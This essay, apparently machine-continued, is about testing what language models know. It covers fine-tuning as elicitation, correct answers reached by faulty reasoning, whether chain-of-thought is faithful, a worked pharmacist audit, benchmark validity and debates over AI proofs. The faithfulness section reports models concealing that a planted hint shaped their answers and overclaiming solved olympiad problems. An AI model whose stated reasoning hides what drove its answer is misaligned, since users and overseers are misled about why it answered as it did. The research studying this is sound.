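Fine-tuning is the strongest form of elicitation and the most likely to teach the model the answer instead of revealing what it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues rule out the obvious case by requiring that the scoring method not be trained on the facts it will be tested on, but whether this is enough depends on what the test is about.

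Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 500 questions about who married whom and then asks about 500 unrelated couples. The first set doesn't reveal the answers to the second, so if the model answers far more of the new questions correctly than it did before fine-tuning, it must have had the facts already, and the training taught it to give them.

With multiplication, however, fine-tuning the pupil-like model on 500 worked products may teach it to carry. It may then get 17 × 24 right, even though that product wasn't in the training set. Keeping the test items separate doesn't prevent this, because the same rule applies to all of them. The mushroom app raises the same problem, since photographs of some destroying angels can teach it to recognise others.

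*Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on the activations of language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A few dozen labelled examples were often enough for the linear models to estimate an economic statistic better than the language models' written answers did. They could also do better with no labels for that statistic, after training on other statistics. In that case, labels can't have taught them the statistic directly, but regions with high incomes tend to have high rents too, so learning to estimate one may help with the other.

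For abilities that follow a rule, the tester can give the same training to a comparison model that she has good reason to think lacks the ability. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them the ability. If only the first improves, after a handful of examples, it probably had most of the ability already, although it may just learn faster. She can also train the first model only on the form of the answer, for instance by teaching the YES-or-NO format with questions unrelated to logic. If it then does better on logic questions, it can't have learned the logic from that training.

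## Checking whether the reasons support the answer

A model that has an ability may still get a particular answer right by luck. Most language models can write out their working, so a tester can check whether it supports the answer.

Suppose a test asks, "A straight fence is 30 metres long, with a post at each end and one every 5 metres in between. How many posts are there?" The fence has 30 ÷ 5 = 6 gaps and one more post than gaps, so the answer is 7. A model might miscalculate 30 ÷ 5 as 7 and then forget to add the extra post. The two errors cancel out, so the model answers 7, and a marker who sees only the final answer gives it a point. If the fence were 40 metres long and the model divided correctly but again forgot the extra post, it would answer 8 instead of 9.

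### Correct answers from faulty mathematics

Researchers call a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning a false positive. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check models' correct answers step by step for missing steps, bad logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The readers could ignore slips that didn't affect the result. False positives were more common on harder problems. They inflated pass@k in particular, because more attempts give a model more chances to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

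Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws in the reasoning behind a small model's correct answers into six kinds. Some of these flaws give the right answer only by luck. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right, but cancelling the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Others are closer to carelessness. In the most common kind (34 cases), the model used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. That causes an error only if x can be 0, so how lucky the answer was depends on how easily the problem could have allowed x to be 0.

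In 21 cases, the model wrote some confused steps and then jumped to the correct result, a jump that Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. They made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of those with other flaws. Some of the problems have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, for which 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6 per cent of the time. The model evidently had some access to the answers without the written steps. Mang and colleagues think it had memorised many of them, though it may also have done part of the calculation without writing it down.

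Four stronger models attempted 32 problems that a small model had only ever solved by faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems where faulty reasoning can easily lead to the correct answer.

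### Marking the answer and the argument

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison. It scores the same solutions twice, once by the answer alone and once by the answer and the steps, for 29 models on 200 new problems written by olympiad medallists. In some problems, the model has to choose which relation always holds between two expressions (≤, ≥, =, <, > or none of these).

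A model comparing a + b with 2√(ab), where a and b are positive, might try a = b = 1, which makes both expressions 2, and then a = 1 and b = 4, which gives 5 and 4. It answers ≥, which is right. Two examples can't prove a rule about all positive numbers, so the solution fails as a proof. But the examples do rule out four of the five wrong options, so the model has distinguished the right answer from those four and was lucky only in rejecting the fifth, "none of these".

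When Sheng and colleagues required sound steps as well as a correct answer, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points. By this standard, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 per cent and o3 about 31 per cent. Language models marked the solutions, and four of them each checked for one kind of flaw. A solution had to pass all four checks, and the model that checked calculations agreed with people only 71 per cent of the time, so some of the fall may come from marking errors.

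In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), eleven models attempted each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times, and two human experts marked every proof out of 7. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models scored below 5 per cent. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The judges also saw a wrong answer follow correct reasoning, when QwQ, a model from Alibaba, worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition but gave "2" as its final answer.

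Models improved quickly at writing proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' marks for models' proofs on 60 problems, half of them at International Mathematical Olympiad level. The models also answered 400 other problems that needed only a short answer. The last model in the table reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
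|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on short answers but half as high on the advanced proofs. The gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure its rate of false positives, because the problems differ and a proof is harder to write than a short answer.

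Expert marks are not exact either. The advanced set included the six problems that Petrov and colleagues had used. On those, o3 scored 52 per cent, whereas the earlier judges had given it 22 per cent. The difference is equivalent to about two of the six proofs, and Petrov and colleagues averaged scores over four attempts.

Because experts are expensive, researchers would like models to mark the proofs. Models can mark short answers well, and the automatic marker that Luong and colleagues built agreed with people on 98.9 per cent of 800 of them. Marking proofs is much harder. When Petrov and colleagues tried o3-mini as a marker, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges had given them 0.9. A marker may give too much credit for a correct result, so *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) instructs its marker neither to accept one in place of a valid argument nor to invent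 objections to steps that follow immediately.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as markers. They planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 olympiad problems, and two experts marked each one. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and no model matched it. The experts gave the same mark only 58 per cent of the time, but were within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time. A reported rate of sound reasoning therefore depends on the marker, and small differences in this rate between models may mean nothing.

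### Correct diagnoses from misread images

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available vision model, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to one of the offered answers. Nine physicians, each responsible for one specialty, answered the questions and then graded the three parts of the model's response.

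GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6 per cent of the time, and the physicians, without looking anything up, did so 77.8 per cent of the time. But 35.5 per cent of the model's correct answers had a flaw in at least one part of the reasons given for them. The image description was flawed in 27.2 per cent of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4 per cent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 per cent. The model therefore gave a correct answer with no flaw in its reasons on only about 53 per cent of all questions.

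The flaws differ in how strongly they suggest that a correct answer was lucky. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two pictures taken from different angles showed the same kind of lesion. It could still have identified the disease from other signs. In another, it chose the right condition, but its written reasoning gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil. That condition is a relevant alternative because it also makes the pupils respond to near objects and not to light, though it has a very different cause.

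On a subset of 34 questions, a second group of physicians agreed only moderately with the first about which image descriptions were flawed. Jin and colleagues also didn't mark the physicians' own reasons, so we can't tell whether the reasons behind a physician's correct answers would have had fewer flaws. The model they tested is long out of date, but the problem persists, as Asadi and colleagues found that leading models of late 2025 wrote convincing reasons based on images they hadn't been given.

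### Counting only soundly reasoned attempts

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, adapt pass@k so that an attempt counts only if the reasoning and the answer are both correct. They call the result CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. If d of n attempts have both, the formula for pass@k becomes:

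> CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer in three of ten attempts, but only once by correct reasoning, its pass@5 is 92 per cent and its CoT-Pass@5 is 50 per cent.

Wen and colleagues introduced the measure in a dispute about a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely. Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that such training raises the score on a single attempt, but that the original model overtakes the trained one when both are given enough attempts. They concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the original model's extra successes were correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

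A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained in this way stayed ahead of the original model on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, and it had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

They also explain why rewarding answers alone could improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, then:

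> average reward = pα + (1 − p)β

With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41. Attempts with correct reasoning receive 0.9 on average and those with faulty reasoning receive 0.2, so training makes the former more common and the latter rarer. But an attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning receives the same reward as one that reaches it through correct reasoning. In a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

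This result is evidence against the idea that training only sharpens guessing, but it comes from one pair of models. The small language model that judged the reasoning had to reject incomplete solutions as well as incorrect ones, so the trained model may have scored higher partly because it wrote out more steps. The result also doesn't show that the ability was new, because the original model might find the same sound solutions less than once in a thousand attempts.

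Developers can also reward the reasoning directly. Mang and colleagues trained two small models, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for its whole solution, as scored by a marker. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the first model found at least one sound solution for 26.7 per cent of the problems and the second for 62.6 per cent. Scoring the whole solution also reduced miracle steps by 71 per cent.

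### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

So far, the markers have checked whether the written reasoning is sound. Sound reasoning may still have played no part in producing the answer. A student who has seen the answer key can work backwards to a correct derivation, and a model might do something similar. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

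The main test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful adds a hint to a question. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a remark such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint's influence in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

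*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was only 35.5 per cent.

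The higher overall figure doesn't show that models became more open between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same responses gave 82.6 per cent overall instead of 69.7. For the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 per cent.

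The result also depends on whether the tester checks the reasoning trace or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and none of its final answers. A user who sees only the final answer would usually not know that a hint had influenced it.

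The hints in this test were wrong, but with a correct hint, the same behaviour would produce a correct answer by luck, along with a plausible derivation. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If other models behave similarly, their reasoning will be least likely to reveal a leaked cue when the cue leads to the right answer.

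Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, since any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. The three small models they tested did not mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. In many settings, replacing this reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases, and the figure reached as high as 60 per cent. In those cases the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

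Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to the same question. With the professor's hint, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. With hints hidden in formatting or labels, extra attempts made little difference. They take the first result as a sign of incomplete reasoning rather than unfaithful reasoning. This is a fair criticism of using the test as a general measure of faithfulness, but it is less helpful to someone trying to detect luck, who usually has only one response to read and needs to know about the cue the model left out.

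### Whether a model needs good reasons

On Goldman's view, a model could know an answer even if its stated reasons were wrong or missing, just as Sam can recognise Judy without being able to say how.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found something similar in models' choices. They asked small models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. A simple formula based on each model's earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of its new ones. The models named the attribute with the most weight in the formula only 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from naming one at random. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula, and these choices had no correct answer. Still, the models chose far more consistently than they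 explained their choices.

Other philosophers hold that a correct belief counts as knowledge only if the person has good reasons for it and believes it for those reasons. On this view, GPT-4V didn't know the diagnosis when it based its answer on a misreading of the image, no matter how often such answers were right.

The two views require different tests. Someone who agrees with Goldman can ignore the explanation, and should change the image so that the correct diagnosis changes, then see whether the model's answer changes to match. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires good reasons should have an expert mark the explanation, then check that the answer depends on it, for instance by altering a step and seeing whether the model reaches a different conclusion. A model could pass either test and fail the other. It might recognise a disease reliably but explain it badly, or give a textbook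 explanation whatever the image shows.

In mathematics, the working is useful even to a follower of Goldman, because it may reveal a faulty method, which she can then expose with a question like the one about the 40-metre fence. People who rely on an explanation also need it to be right, whichever view of knowledge they hold. For example, a doctor who reads that a scan shows a mass in the left lung may act on that detail as well as on the diagnosis.

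### Proofs that a computer can check

For some mathematics, a tester can avoid both fallible markers and unfaithful explanations. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. As Wang and colleagues point out, such proofs can't be false positives in the way that ordinary solutions can. The fence solution would fail at 30 ÷ 5 = 7, and a miracle step would fail for lack of a justification. A proof that passes is valid however the model arrived at it. But the model may have needed thousands of attempts, so one success doesn't show that it could prove a similar theorem.

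The program checks the proof against the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original question into that statement. Wang and colleagues describe this translation as a significant challenge. Suppose the task is to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal statement is only that some even number greater than 2 is. The program will then correctly accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof.

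Real mistranslations can be harder to spot. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula that looks like the one in the question may mean something else. If the task is to find all the solutions of an equation, a model might also answer "the set of all numbers that satisfy the equation" and prove that this is correct without solving the equation. Someone who knows what the question meant therefore still has to read the formal statement and any answer it contains, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

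## From test results to a claim of knowledge

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, so a tester has to infer what a model knows from its right and wrong answers. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to suggest antibiotics. A pharmacist gives the model 1,000 short cases, each with four drugs to choose from, and it picks the right drug in 900 of them.

### An audit of 1,000 pairs

The pharmacist has to decide which alternatives matter before she can say what those 900 answers show. Many of the hospital's patients can't take the usual drug because they have an allergy, are pregnant or have failing kidneys. She therefore copies each case and adds one of these facts, so that another of the four drugs becomes the right one. For example, an adult with strep throat would normally get amoxicillin. If he is severely allergic to penicillin, amoxicillin could kill him, and the right choice from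 the list is azithromycin. She describes allergies and pregnancies in words but gives kidney function as a laboratory value, as the hospital's notes do. Two colleagues answer the altered cases without seeing her answer key, and she rewrites any case on which they disagree with it.

The model then answers every case in a new conversation, with the drugs in random order. It gets 650 of the altered cases right, and both cases right in 600 pairs.

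| | Altered case right | Altered case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original case right** | 600 | 300 |
| **Original case wrong** | 50 | 50 |

In 300 pairs, the model was right about the original patient but wrong about the other one, for whom the alternative she tried was true. Those 300 correct answers are therefore no evidence that the model could tell the two cases apart. They make up a third of its correct answers on the original cases.

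She takes the 900 pairs in which the original answer was correct and sorts them by the fact she added. She also separates errors that repeat the old drug from errors that name a new one.

| Added fact | Original right | Altered also right | Old drug repeated | New wrong drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 360 | 324 | 18 | 18 |
| Pregnancy | 300 | 198 | 66 | 36 |
| Failing kidneys | 240 | 78 | 126 | 36 |
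| **Total** | **900** | **600** | **210** | **90** |

If the 300 errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong drugs, about 100 would have repeated the old one. But 210 did, mostly in the kidney cases, where the model kept the usual drug for more than half the patients.

Some of the 600 double successes may be lucky. Suppose that whenever the model noticed the added fact but didn't know what to give instead, it picked one of the four drugs at random. Its 90 new wrong answers fell on two drugs, or about 45 on each, so we should expect about 45 guesses to have hit the right drug and another 45 to have hit the old one:

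> right about both patients, without guessing on the altered case: 600 − 45 = 555
>
> old drug repeated for some reason other than a guess: 210 − 45 = 165

The model may also have guessed on the original cases. In 50 pairs, it got only the altered case right. If it guessed at the original in all 50, and three-quarters of such guesses are wrong, then it probably guessed right in about 17 other pairs. Subtracting those would leave about 538 pairs. These figures are rough, since a model that can rule out two drugs will guess right more often. Asking each question several times would give better estimates. Sampling adds further uncertainty. With 600 successes in 1,000 pairs, the model's long-run rate on such pairs probably lies between 57 and 63 per cent.

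The pharmacist can now write her claim:

In cases written like these, the model chose the right drug from a list of four on a single attempt for about 90 per cent of ordinary patients. When we added one condition to the cases it got right, it also chose correctly in 90 per cent of those with an allergy, 66 per cent with a pregnancy, and 33 per cent with a laboratory value indicating failing kidneys. The margins of error for these three rates are about 3, 5 and 6 percentage points, respectively. We did not correct any of the rates for guessing, test patients with two such conditions, or ask the model to name a drug without a list.

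The importance of the kidney result depends on where the model is used. A kidney ward can't rely on its suggestions at all. A student health centre will seldom encounter the problem, but it may still want a safeguard because the wrong drug could do serious harm.

### The argument from breadth

A defender of the model might find this claim too cautious. The same model can probably also pass law exams, write programs and translate poetry, and it seems odd to judge each success in isolation.

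The best-known argument of this kind is in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). They hold that current language models have general intelligence, which they define as strong performance in each of many domains. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge models the same way. They write, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

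Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's summary for the University of California. The lowest requires ordinary conversation, and the next requires olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. In their February 2026 comment, Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had met the first two.

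The argument concerns intelligence, but it also applies to knowledge. A model that habitually chooses the longest option may score well on a multiple-choice biology test, but that habit won't help it write a working program. Explaining all of a model's successes as luck requires a separate piece of luck for each kind of test, and eventually an ability to tell true from false is the simpler explanation. However, the successes may have a common cause other than this ability. If a developer trained a model on many public benchmarks, its scores in law, medicine and mathematics could all rise.

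This objection doesn't apply to problems that nobody had solved, because there was no answer for the model to have seen. De Toffoli and Duede list several from 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and solutions to hundreds of other open questions in October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to n can differ from a simple estimate.

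The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). That is probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they also confirmed the code states the hypothesis correctly and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software. Nobody could guess such a proof, and errors in it can't cancel out.

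Some smaller results are less secure as evidence, because a problem considered open may already have a published solution that nobody has noticed. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes a paper on Erdős problems which acknowledges that four AI-assisted solutions, first announced as new, were already in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 article had answered a fifth problem, apparently without its authors realising. A model might have learned from such sources. An overlooked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hardly credible, since mathematicians have published hundreds of results that depend on the hypothesis and would have noticed a proof.

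It is less clear how much of the ability belongs to the model. Alpöge is an expert who worked with Claude, and De Toffoli and Duede describe a heated dispute about how much people and AI each contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. Lean also did some of the discriminating. Aaronson observes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been withdrawn after someone mistook a faulty proof for a sound one. A model may therefore be far better at finding proofs than at telling, without Lean, which of its attempts are valid. But finding this proof took extraordinary ability, because a random search would never have produced it.

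De Toffoli and Duede mainly object that a proof should give people insight they can share, which 17 million lines of code do not. This objection gives mathematicians a good reason to keep working on the Riemann hypothesis, but no reason to doubt that the method that produced the proof can distinguish truth from falsehood.

### What a score covers

Broad success shows that a model has many abilities, but it doesn't show the limits of each one. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with tests of personality and intelligence. They say a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

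Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. They also describe how researchers justify their benchmarks, and a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never argued that it was.

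Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, to show how a benchmark's sample of problems can limit a claim. The problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger ones. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, limits claims about reasoning because its problems also require reading and calculation. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but a researcher who describes a high score as evidence of "logical reasoning" is making a wider claim, for which the benchmark's developers gave little support. The pharmacist would make the same mistake if she wrote that her model had sound clinical judgement.

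*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking such wider claims statistically. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should be less closely related to those on tests of something else (discriminant validity, which is a property of tests and not the same as discriminative knowledge). In the simplest model of this kind, each score combines a shared ability with an error of its own:

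> score on benchmark i = aᵢ × ability + errorᵢ

The number aᵢ is larger for benchmarks that depend more on the ability. Using aᵢ to judge what a benchmark measures is better than trusting its name, but a shared shortcut would produce the same pattern of scores. If some developers had trained on all the public mathematics benchmarks and others on none, scores on those benchmarks would rise and fall together even if every model reasoned equally well.

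Examiners also assume that one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, which, as Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review), lets them test a few and infer the rest. She argues that AI abilities are "jagged", meaning that a system can do excellently on some problems and fail surprisingly on others much like them. Bar examiners also assume that the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books. Potemkin understanding is a more formal version of the same problem, in which a model may have misunderstandings that an exam for people was never designed to catch.

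Some of Mitchell's examples are dated, such as the irrelevant remarks that used to mislead models in arithmetic problems. But the general pattern persists, as the counting errors on Humanity's First Exam show.

Models still have abilities even if those abilities are uneven. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) suggests that models extrapolate from their training data in a direction set by the prompt, and hallucinate when this takes them outside the range of correct answers. That would explain both their wide successes and their odd failures, and it is compatible with discriminative knowledge. If extrapolation leads the pharmacist's model to switch drugs whenever a patient has an allergy, the model can distinguish those patients from others, however it learned to.

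### Failures that mislead

Failing a test can be as misleading about what a model knows as passing one. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by Millière and Rathkopf, illustrates the difference with two students. One passes an exam by cheating, and the other knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect a model of passing without the relevant competence but seldom consider that it may have failed despite having it.

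Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes his method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support, as if surprised. Their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. The same method can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence of a real limit than his failure to speak.

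Firestone applies this to image classifiers that confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "some black and white bars". When he and a colleague gave people the same restriction, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. In another case, nine networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. Firestone accepts this failure as a real difference between those networks and people. The networks are now old, but the result is still a useful example of a failure that seemed real even after a search for other explanations.

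Language models face restrictions of their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, being tested on whether they can track another person's mistaken belief. Such a model may give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one even if it cannot answer in the required format.

Testers may also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing machines with an inflated picture of human ability. A linguist may dismiss a person's grammatical mistake as a lapse of attention, then treat the same mistake by a model as proof that it hasn't learned the rule.

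This reasoning can excuse any failure. A defender of the pharmacist's model could always say that it knows which drugs are safe for failing kidneys but that something prevented it from showing this. Testing the excuse requires naming the obstacle and removing it. Perhaps the model knows the rule but can't interpret the laboratory value. To check, the pharmacist could replace the value with the words "advanced kidney disease" and run the 240 cases again. A rise from 78 correct answers to 200 would show that the excuse was sound, but a rise to only 80 would show that the laboratory value doesn't explain most of the failures.

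Even a score of 200 wouldn't make the model safe to use, because the hospital's notes contain values instead of those words. But she would know from the score what to repair. She could have a program translate the values into words before the model reads the notes, whereas a model that didn't know the rule would need to learn it.

### Results that would change minds

Much of the dispute is about whether success on tested items carries over to untested ones. Each side could take a position before a new test. Suppose the pharmacist plans a fourth set of pairs, in which the patient already takes a medicine that reacts badly with the usual antibiotic. Someone who believes in broad ability should predict a score close to the 90 per cent for allergies, since both sets require the model to notice a reason to avoid a drug. A sceptic should decline to predict any particular score. The kidney result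 favours the sceptic, at least until the pharmacist has tried those cases in words. If models did about as well as predicted in a dozen previously untested fields, the sceptic would have good reason to accept wider claims. If the scores varied widely from the predictions, the defender of broad ability would have to go back to reporting results for one alternative at a time.

Sceptics have sometimes made such predictions and been wrong. In the discussion on Leiter Reports, several contributors argued that models can only interpolate, or fill the gaps between examples they have seen. One wrote that there was no reason to expect original proofs from models, but they produced many within the year. Another contributor doubted that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation was useful, because text can vary in so many ways that almost every new question lies outside the known examples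 in some respect.

People also disagree about whether a bizarre failure discredits a model's successes. Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately, but was more likely to label a lesion malignant if a ruler was in the picture, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. As with Oscar's wolves and dachshunds, the question is whether the right and wrong answers come from the same features. A tester can remove the rulers from correctly classified pictures of malignant lesions. If the network now labels many of them benign, it was relying on the ruler for its successes as well as its errors. If it still labels them malignant, the ruler error is a separate fault and doesn't discredit those successes.

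We don't know how often models fail on open mathematical problems. A developer could publish a list of 100 problems before starting, then report how many the model solved, how many attempts it needed, and how many faulty proofs it endorsed before Lean rejected them. A high success rate with few false endorsements would support the view that the model itself can tell valid proofs from invalid ones. If the model solved only a few problems and confidently endorsed thousands of faulty proofs, that would suggest Lean did most of the discriminating.

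For some critics, no score would be enough. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to any typed question without being at all intelligent. He argues that we should infer intelligence from all the evidence, including how a system came about. A shopper can tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree, but not if she knows that the shops are full of convincing imitations. Her position is then much like Henry's among the barn façades. Evidence about the process that produces a model's answers, such as the experiments on activations, could persuade Maudlin.

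The look-up table objection is weaker against claims of discriminative knowledge than against claims of intelligence. Whoever filled in the table had to know the right answer to every question, including both halves of each matched pair, and so had already done the discriminating before the test. They could not have entered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because no one had found one.

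Edward Feser goes further in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argues that defining intelligence by what a system can do is like defining gold as a yellowish metal, which would include pyrite. In his view, computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning, so better performance is only better imitation, as when a stage magician improves his tricks. No benchmark could change this conclusion, because it doesn't rest on performance. Feser could accept every figure in the pharmacist's tables and still deny that the model understands what an allergy is.
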